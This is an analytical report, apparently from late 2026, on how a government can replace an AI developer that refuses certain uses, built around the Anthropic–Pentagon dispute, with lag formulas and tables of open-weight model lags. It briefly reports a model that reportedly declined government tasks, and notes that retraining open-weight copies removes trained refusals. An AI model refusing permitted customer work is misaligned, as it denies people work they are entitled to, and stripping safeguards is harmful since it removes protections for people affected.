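# How far behind the frontier an AI supplier can be and still defeat other suppliers' refusal to serve a government

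## Why does it matter how good the willing supplier's model is?

Governments that want the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) buy it from private companies, which set conditions on its use. A developer may let a defence ministry use its model to translate documents or write software, but not to watch the population. The ministry can accept the limit, try to force the company to drop it, or look for another supplier. If it finds one, whether the developer's refusal prevents anything depends largely on how good the other supplier's model is.

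The models at issue are general-purpose models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given date, so a model can lead the field one winter and trail it by the next without having changed. A frontier model may also be less capable at a particular job than its overall standing suggests. The report calls the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level science questions still make mistakes when counting the objects in an image. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as the frontier alternatives to Anthropic's Claude, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

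A developer's control over a model depends on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers usually send their requests to computers that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can then watch for misuse, block requests and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and run it in private. Nobody can recall those copies, and their owners can retrain them, a known way to remove a model's trained refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the risks of open-weight models as fundamentally challenging, and says the advanced ones are only several months behind the proprietary frontier.

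A usage restriction is a developer's rule against using its model for some purpose. Anthropic has a Usage Policy for all its customers but will adjust it for some governments. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it may permit carefully selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but it keeps its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. Its criteria include an agency's legal authority and the extent of independent and democratic oversight. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, pointed out in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026) that terms like these are common in government software contracts.

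Developers can put a restriction into the contract or into the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had done both for its military customers, with limits in its contracts and safeguards built into Claude. According to Ball, OpenAI relied more on the technology for its military agreement, so a system that OpenAI controls could classify a request as domestic mass surveillance and decline it. A contract term is weaker if the supplier cannot see what the customer does on a classified network. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that people familiar with the matter disagreed about how much Anthropic could see.

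A refusal is a supplier's decision not to let a government use its model for some purpose. The supplier can refuse by contract, through its usage policy or by withdrawing. A willing supplier is any source of a model that the government can use for that purpose, including weights that the government downloads and runs itself.

The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for every lawful purpose. The company would not drop two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. Its chief executive repeated the refusal on 26 February (Dario Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Pentagon's spokesman had said that it was interested in neither use and wanted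 AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

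### When every frontier developer refuses

When a supplier refuses to sell a product, the buyer loses only the difference between that product and the best alternative it can get. Suppose an agency wants to sort a million documents, and the model it can't have would misfile 2 in every 100 while the model it can have would misfile 4. The refusal leaves the agency with 20,000 extra errors and the trouble of changing suppliers, but it can still sort the documents. The refusal would keep the agency from using AI for the job only if the available model were much worse. If that model misfiled 40 in every 100, for example, the agency might have to hire people or give up the project.

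More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their description of the Pentagon's approach: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." One company giving in is enough to defeat the others' refusal, provided that its model is good.

If the willing supplier is at the frontier, the government loses little capability when all the others refuse. This is roughly what happened in 2026. Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in mid-February, but xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok there before the ban, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.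 In August, Pentagon officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI systems despite the ban.

Officials have an interest in how disruptive the switch appears. In February, during the talks, a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. In March, after the decision, Michael told reporters that the disruption was "minimal" and the workflows very similar, according to Breaking Defense. The February remark is probably more candid, since it weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position. But it concerned the work of switching, which a government has to do even when the new model is as good as the old one.

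The outcome is much less clear if every frontier developer refuses. The government then has to use the next-best model, and the effect of the refusal depends on how far that model trails the frontier on the task the government has in mind. No government is known to have faced this, but it is plausible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested during the dispute that his company and most of the field share Anthropic's red lines, O'Brien and Toropin reported. Google had already given up one military contract in 2018, after its engineers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage.

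A source told Axios that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and one such company is enough to undermine a joint refusal by the others. So it matters a good deal whether xAI's model, Grok, is at the frontier. If it isn't, a joint refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026 would have left the Pentagon relying on a second-tier developer, one whose best model regularly trails the frontier.

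A wide gap can work against the companies that refuse. When the substitute is poor, refusal hurts the government more, which makes the government less likely to tolerate it. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the removal of Claude's safeguards. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the government's case for overriding one company's property rights extremely weak so long as it could sign a voluntary contract with half a dozen competitors. By the same reasoning, the case for compulsion gets stronger as the competitors' models get worse.

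### What a government could use instead

Four kinds of substitute would remain. They differ in quality, and also in who can take them away.

A government could buy a closed model from a second-tier developer. The developer would also supply engineers, updates and help installing the model on secure networks, and a smaller company might be very glad of the contract. But the government would again depend on a company that could change its mind, perhaps under pressure from its staff, as Google did in 2018.

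The government could instead run an open-weight model from a domestic developer, and then nobody could withdraw its copy. In their March 2026 essay *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the Pentagon had plenty of options even if no big technology company would supply it, because it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. They give no source for that number, and an agency can deploy a model without trusting it with anything hard. The government would also have to find its own engineers and computers, and it would depend on domestic developers continuing to publish the weights of good models. A developer that wanted to join a refusal could stop publishing, although every model it had already released would stay in circulation.

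Foreign open-weight models give a government more models to choose from. For Washington these are mainly Chinese, while for most other governments they also include American ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the US government's review process for AI exempts open models, including many that Chinese firms now produce. Exemption from review does not amount to approval for sensitive work. An agency can keep its data from a foreign developer by running the weights on isolated machines, but it would still have to worry about undisclosed behaviour that the developer had trained into the model. Officials who had just labelled an American company a "supply chain risk" would also have to justify replacing its model with a Chinese one.

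Finally, a government could keep using an older frontier model that it already has. Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government, after deployment. This suggests that a supplier's withdrawal would not by itself disable the copy a government already has, though further use of the copy might well breach the contract.

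However, an abandoned copy stops improving and falls further behind the frontier with every new release. It also keeps its safeguards. The court cited times when the model had supposedly declined government tasks, and Anthropic later resolved those problems. If the two sides broke off relations, the government would have to resolve any such problems without Anthropic's help.

### Is the next best model good enough?

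People who followed the 2026 dispute closely came to opposite conclusions about how much a government would lose if it had to use a weaker model.

Some think that a supplier behind the frontier is good enough for most of what governments want. Schneier and Sanders describe AI models as increasingly commodified. They say the leading companies overtake one another in small steps every few months, and users prefer the best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. Patel argues that even if every frontier company refused to help with surveillance, a government could use an open-weight model that is not at the frontier. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), expected alternative systems to be good enough for the Pentagon's overall AI objectives.

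These claims are narrower than they look. Feldstein was talking about replacing Claude with a comparable model, which tells us little about a model a year behind. The six-in-ten figure measures which answers people prefer, and the models could easily differ a lot on the few tasks hard enough to separate them.

Others think the best models differ enough for one supplier's refusal to hinder a government. In Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications. Unnamed insiders in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called Claude vastly better for warfare than anything else on the market and said its rivals could need months to come close.

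The official's word "behind" may refer to installation and tailoring as much as to the underlying models, because Claude had been on the classified networks for some time and the others had not. If the rivals need months, as the insiders claim, a government that can wait that long loses little by being refused, but one that cannot may lose a lot. The two camps could therefore agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about whether it matters.

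The best evidence for the second camp is how officials responded when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful cyber capabilities that they badly wanted. Agencies began testing it despite the Pentagon's quarrel with the company, and by May the White House was moving towards a reconciliation, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). I would not read too much into the testing alone, since the agencies were testing other companies' most advanced cyber models at the same time.

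 The thaw is harder to explain away, because the administration had spent months trying to do without the company.

Officials were drawn to Mythos for cybersecurity, while Anthropic's two limits concerned surveillance and weapons. A government may need the best model for one kind of work and be refused it for another. One source told Axios that the "all lawful use" standard hardly mattered on unclassified systems, where people mostly want help with their PowerPoint slides. At the other extreme, Amodei held that even frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. If he was right, his refusal to allow that use did not deprive the Pentagon of anything it could safely have used in 2026. It would put the Pentagon at a disadvantage only once frontier models were reliable enough and the substitutes were not.

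How good the willing supplier's model must be also depends on whether the government splits its purchases. Anthropic wanted to keep serving the Pentagon with its two limits in place, so the department could in principle have kept Claude for the uses Anthropic allowed and turned to a more willing supplier for the rest. The substitute would then have needed to be adequate only for the refused uses. Because the department dropped Anthropic altogether, the replacements also had to be good enough for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and the other work Claude had been doing without dispute.

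## How can one work out how long a lag a government can accept?

Whether a gap of some months between two models matters depends on when the best models first became able to do the task the government wants done. If they could do it three years ago, the government can buy from a supplier that is a long way behind, but if they learned to do it last month, it would at least have to wait for that supplier to catch up. The method below turns this into dates. It is this report's own simplification and leaves out several things, some of them important, which are discussed later.

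The method needs three quantities:

- T is the date on which a frontier model first met the standard that the government sets for the task.
- L is the supplier's lag, the number of months after T at which the supplier's own model meets the same standard.
- F is the fielding time, the number of months the government needs to approve, install and connect a model before staff can use it.

The supplier's model is adequate from T + L, and staff can use it from T + L + F. Suppose a frontier model first transcribed a language well enough for a police force in January 2025 (T). A supplier eight months behind (L) reaches that standard in September 2025. If fielding (F) takes 3 months, officers have the model in December 2025. If it takes 18 months, they have it in March 2027.

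Lag and fielding time count equally here. A frontier model that took 18 months to install would reach the same officers in July 2026, seven months after the weaker model that was quicker to install. So even a government that no supplier had refused might prefer the weaker model if it were in a hurry.

### Tasks with a fixed standard

Transcription is a threshold task, meaning that the standard stays where it is and a model that meets it once meets it for good. At any date t, the longest lag at which a supplier's model is good enough for such a task is simply

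acceptable lag = t − T

or t − T − F, if the government wants the model already installed by then. In the police example the acceptable lag is 12 months in January 2026 and 24 months in January 2027. It grows by a month every month. If suppliers trail by months rather than years, as the measurements in the next section suggest, the acceptable lag overtakes the actual one fairly soon. From then on, a refusal by every frontier developer doesn't stop the government from getting a model that can do the job.

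Before T, the acceptable lag is negative, so no supplier's AI is good enough. Fully autonomous weapons were still at this stage in 2026, if Amodei was right about them.

L is hard to know in advance because nobody can measure a supplier's lag until the supplier has caught up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag of the leading open-weight models at four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI adds that this result does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps at the frontier. Anyone who uses the method for a new capability is therefore guessing L from the lags on older ones.

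### When a supplier withdraws a model already in use

A government that loses a model it relies on has a different problem, because work stops until the replacement is running. Let R be the date on which the supplier withdraws. If the substitute was already adequate by then, the government only has to field it. Otherwise the government first has to wait for the substitute to become good enough. The old model may stay in use for a phase-out of P months, which shortens the gap. Altogether,

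gap in service = max(0, T + L − R) + F − P

where "max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets, and a negative total counts as no gap.

In this example, the supplier is eight months behind the frontier and the phase-out lasts six months, the time President Trump gave the Pentagon. The example uses two fielding times, three months for a quick installation and 18 months for a slow one, because of the replacements described in a later section.

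| When a frontier model first met the standard | Gap if fielding takes 3 months | Gap if fielding takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the withdrawal | none | 12 months |
| 2 months before the withdrawal | 3 months | 18 months |

In the top row, the substitute had been good enough for 16 months when the original supplier withdrew. A quick installation finishes three months before the phase-out ends. A slow one leaves staff without a model for a year, but the lag doesn't cause that wait, because it would be just as long with a substitute from a supplier level with the frontier.

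In the bottom row, the government waits six months for the substitute to become adequate. Adding the fielding time of 3 or 18 months gives 9 or 24 months, and subtracting the six-month phase-out leaves a gap of 3 or 18. With a frontier supplier, there would be no gap if installation were quick and a 12-month gap if it were slow. The lag therefore adds three months to the gap with quick installation and six with slow. Even for a capability only two months old, slow installation lengthens the gap more than an eight-month lag does.

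The same formula gives the acceptable lag. If the government can bear a gap of G months, it can accept any lag up to

(R − T) + P + G − F

provided that F is no longer than P + G. With the two-month-old capability, the quick installation and no tolerance for a gap, this comes to 2 + 6 + 0 − 3, or five months. If F is longer than P + G, no supplier is good enough, whatever its lag, unless the government has started the installation before the withdrawal.

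Governments can do better than the formula suggests if they plan ahead. An agency could install the substitute while it is still inadequate and upgrade when the newer version arrives, so that the two waits overlap. In the bottom row, this would remove the 3-month gap and cut the 18-month gap to 12 months, as long as the upgrade needed little further approval. An agency could also have a second supplier approved before it loses the first, as the Pentagon had begun to do with Grok. For a company that refuses, a long, orderly phase-out is the considerate way to leave a customer, but it also gives the customer time to make the refusal harmless.

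### Tasks whose standard keeps rising

In a contest task, the standard rises because an opponent's tools improve. For example, a model that could break into a company's network last year may fail this year if the company has since used a newer model to find and fix its weak points. T moves forward each time the opponent upgrades, so the acceptable lag doesn't grow over time as it does for transcription.

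To put a number on what a lag costs in a contest, one needs some measure of how fast models improve. The best known comes from METR, a research non-profit, which gives models software and research tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR (2026), its first results, released in March 2025, showed this length doubling about every seven months. Growth has been faster lately, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time since late 2024 at about four months. If the doubling time is D months, a supplier L months behind can finish tasks of

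2^(−L/D)

times the frontier's length. With a doubling time of four months, lags of 4, 8 and 12 months leave a half, a quarter and an eighth. When the frontier model can manage a 16-hour task, the model eight months behind can manage one of four hours.

One can also start from the share q of the frontier's length that the government needs. The acceptable lag is then D × log₂(1/q), where D is the doubling time. If half the frontier's length is enough, the acceptable lag is one doubling time, and it stays the same from year to year.

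This assumes the opponent has the best model in the world, and many opponents don't. If the opponent's tools are six months behind the frontier, a supplier with an eight-month lag puts the government only two months behind its opponent, with about 70% of the opponent's task length. The time each side takes to field a model also adds to its lag. A model that is eight months behind when approval begins and takes three months to install is 11 months behind when it enters use, and it falls further behind until it is replaced.

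#### How sure is the doubling time?

The four-month figure could easily be wrong by half. When METR revised its measurements in January 2026, it found a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole series since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024. AISI used METR's data with a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months if Anthropic's Mythos Preview is included. For its own cyber tasks, AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026.

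| Doubling time | Length left at a 4-month lag | At 8 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (METR, since 2024) | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 months (the round figure used above) | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | 52% | 28% | 14% |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks) | 55% | 31% | 17% |
| 196.5 days (METR, since 2019) | 65% | 42% | 28% |

The percentages are calculated from the published doubling times. An eight-month lag might leave a supplier with between a seventh and two fifths of the frontier's length, and a quarter is a reasonable central guess.

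The choice of tasks explains part of the spread. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in its horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. The two estimates also rest on somewhat different sets of models. Long tasks are scarce, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 that should take eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* objected to the older task set on these grounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours, yet received a horizon of 59 minutes. The essay warned against using so few tasks to compare open models with closed ones, and the same warning applies to estimating a supplier's lag from the chart.

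However, the conversion above uses only the doubling time, which is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

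Being limited to tasks a quarter as long also matters more at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A supplier that manages 7-minute tasks when the frontier manages 30-minute ones is therefore hardly worse off, while one that manages 75 minutes when the frontier manages five hours is meaningfully less capable. The frontier passed 30 minutes some time ago, so a lag probably matters more now than it did when chatbots were new.

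There is a good case that the METR trend exaggerates what a lag costs in ordinary work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the length of task AI can handle inside real companies is far shorter and grows much more slowly. If so, a supplier that is behind loses less ground each month. The company figures themselves still show a sizeable cost. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. An organisation stuck with the March agents, a lag of seven months, would have succeeded about half as often. (Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning to use the agents better, so even this could overstate the effect of the models.)

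On the other hand, progress may be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and found that scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the doubling time for task length fell to two months, a supplier eight months behind could handle tasks only a sixteenth as long as frontier models could. A supplier could therefore stop being competitive even if its lag in months did not grow.

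All of this concerns work whose success a computer can check. METR's November update, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also covered tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Where even the frontier model fails at such tasks, its lead over the substitute is of little use to a government.

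### What the dates leave out

The method treats a model as either good enough for a job or not. But a weaker model can usually do the job with more mistakes, and the government decides how many it will accept.

Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. If a job has 50 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job about 60% of the time, while one with a 97% success rate per step finishes it about 22% of the time. A supplier's model could therefore nearly match the frontier on short questions and still be too unreliable for long tasks.

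In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that a model's 50% horizon does not mean one can hand over all shorter tasks. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Nobody can yet say how far behind a supplier is at that level, because METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a date T taken from coding tests is little use for judging a clerk's job.

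Staff can make up for a weaker model by checking its work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, checking the model's attempt takes ten minutes, and the person does the task by hand whenever the model has failed. With a model that succeeds 90% of the time, each task takes an average of 16 minutes of staff time. With a substitute that succeeds 70% of the time, it takes 28 minutes, so the agency still saves more than half of its staff's time even though the substitute fails three times as often. But this depends on checking being quick. If checking an analysis takes as long as writing it, neither model saves any time unless the agency is willing to use its work unchecked. In that case the 20-point gap between the models matters a great deal, because nobody catches the failures.

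The substitute tends to be cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run through a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agency that hosts the weights itself would pay different amounts and would need the hardware. An agency can partly make up for a cheap model's lower reliability by running it many times and keeping the attempt that works. If each try has a 20% chance of success, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. This helps only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will often fail all ten times. On the network test, V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model that had not been at the frontier.

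The government's tolerance for errors may matter more than any of these. It sets the standard, and therefore T. An agency that has to defend each decision in court may need an error rate of one in a thousand, which frontier models reach late or never. One that answers to nobody, and whose mistakes fall on other people, may accept one in ten, which frontier models reached long ago. Even for the same task, the two agencies' acceptable lags could differ by years. The least careful governments are thus the easiest to supply, and they are probably also the ones developers would most want to refuse.

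### How cheaper training spreads a capability

The distinction between threshold and contest tasks has a close relative in earlier work on how AI capabilities spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, and in 2021 it cost $5. They write a model's performance as

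p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power, f_h turns the money into computing operations, and f_a turns the operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. This has two results. Reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can do it, which they call the access effect. And any given budget buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

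They illustrate this with a "Capability X". The biggest spender reaches it first, at T in the notation above. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it at T + L, and eventually an individual can afford it. By T + L the leader has moved on to something better, but that doesn't matter to a government that needs only Capability X.

A threshold task resembles what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later progress brought little benefit and smaller developers could catch up. But a ceiling is a stronger condition, because it requires extra performance to be useless to everybody, not just unnecessary for this particular government. There should therefore be many more threshold tasks than ceilings. The other case Pilz and colleagues describe, zero-sum competition, corresponds to contest tasks.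 In algorithmic trading, for example, a small advantage in speed can bring outsized rewards, so leaders may keep winning with models that are only slightly better.

The paper's analysis supports the method in outline but gives no figures in months. It also gives a reason to be careful about L. According to the paper, the biggest spenders have been raising their budgets faster than others and keeping more of their algorithms secret, and both widen the gap. But a leader that publishes its weights closes the gap at once for everybody who downloads them. Whether the gap widens or closes, a supplier that has already reached Capability X keeps it.

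### What a delay is worth to those who refuse

If a refusal usually delays a government and seldom stops it, the value of the refusal depends on what happens during the delay. Helen Toner discusses a similar delay for terrorists and criminals in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of a fixed capability falls quickly, and she thinks that trying to keep it out of everyone's hands for good would require ever more invasive controls and still fail. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society can prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had made a related case for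 reducing the harm from a capability once it has spread, alongside efforts to control its spread.

If all the frontier developers refuse to supply a new use of AI, they delay it by roughly L months, assuming that the substitute takes no longer to install. In that time, a legislature could forbid the use or require a warrant for it, courts could rule on it, and people who expect to be targets could change how they communicate. If a law takes 12 months to pass and the lag is eight months, a legislature that starts work when the frontier model appears finishes four months too late. Toner advises lengthening the buffer by also forecasting the capability before it arrives. With six months' warning, the legislature has 14 months and finishes two months early. A publicized refusal may be part of that warning, since legislators can't act on a planned use they don't know about.

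The comparison with terrorists fails in one respect. A government would organise or pay for most of the preparations Toner lists, such as educating the operators of critical infrastructure or stockpiling protective equipment, but a government that seeks the capability has no wish to prepare society against itself. The delay is therefore most useful in countries where a legislature or a court can overrule the executive. Where the executive controls both, nobody is likely to pass the law, however long the lag.

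Even there, delaying a new form of surveillance by eight months spares people from it for that time. The delay protects them less if the government can record everything now and analyse the recordings once it has an adequate model, because it would then catch people who spoke freely during the delay.

If frontier models have long been able to do a threshold task, the buffer has already run out. A developer that refuses in 2026 to do what a supplier eight months behind could already do in 2024 gains no time from the supplier's lag, and at most some months from the trouble of installing a replacement. Toner also points out that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much more capable, which would shrink L without any new model appearing. In a contest task, however, the disadvantage lasts as long as the supplier stays behind, so those who refuse benefit whether or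 not a law passes by a particular date.

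## How far behind are the suppliers a government could turn to?

Published estimates put the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, between two and eight months behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind in December 2026. Closed models from companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have ranged from roughly level with the frontier to almost eight months behind, though some of those figures date from 2025.

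Researchers get most of these numbers by testing an open-weight model, finding a frontier model that did about equally well, and counting the months between the two releases. Their answers differ because they use different tests, count from different dates, and disagree about what "equally well" means.

### The main estimates

The longest series of estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

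The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier because its results resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-5. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which a Beijing company released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which puts it six months behind.

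*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on that index. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 64 days earlier.

Several groups, including AISI, have measured the lag on cyber tasks alone. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from ones suited to somebody with a technical background to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind. Both lags were shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. In simulated attacks on whole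 networks, GLM-5.2's lag was nearly seven months, though AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The US standards institute estimated that the model was around four months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry used Epoch's cyber index and estimated a longer lag for the same model. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research had found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used METR's method of comparing models by the length of task they can complete.

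| Source | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2023 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 | Five fields, including two held-out benchmarks | 8 months |
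| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | Four fields, including one held-out benchmark | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | Cyber: short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder, 2026 | Open models with closed ones | Cyber: 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
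| US standards institute, in The Straits Times, 2026 | GLM-5.3 with leading US models | Cyber | about 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

A held-out benchmark is one whose questions are unpublished, so that developers cannot train their models on them.

### Why Epoch's months and points do not match

Epoch puts open models 8 points and four months behind the frontier in 2026, but these two figures look inconsistent. Epoch also reports that the top score on the index has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of six and a half to seven months.

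This is because Epoch AI is more lenient when it counts months. For each day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates every model's score. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the redraws, Epoch treats it as having caught up with that frontier model. A model that is probably somewhat worse than an older frontier model can therefore count as its equal. The 8 points are the plain difference between the two scores, with no such allowance.

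Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By these scores alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But each score could be off by several points, so K2.6 may well equal Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model, and the newer the model it equals, the shorter its lag.

According to Epoch, the average lag would be six months if an open model counted as level only once it had the higher score. That is close to what 8 points would suggest. This figure is more useful to a government that wants the substitute to be at least as good as the frontier model was, since a one-in-twenty chance of being better gives little assurance of that.

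### Which dates and which models count

Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days on 3 December. The 64-day figure is a lag in the sense used in the previous section. The 93-day figure measures how out of date the best open-weight model was on 3 December, and this measure grows daily until someone releases a better one.

Epoch averages the lag over every day in its period, so its figure includes the waits between releases. CAISI and AISI measure lags roughly from release to release. If Epoch did the same, its lags would be shorter still.

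Researchers also have to decide whether the frontier includes models that the public cannot use. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch leaves out models with too few public results and warns that this may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, because leading companies do not always release their best models.

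Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. A supplier exactly on the trend would therefore look level with the frontier if Mythos were left out and well behind if it were included. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that it was only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Leaving out Mythos would therefore have moved the date T by a few weeks at most.

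### The gap is wider on harder work

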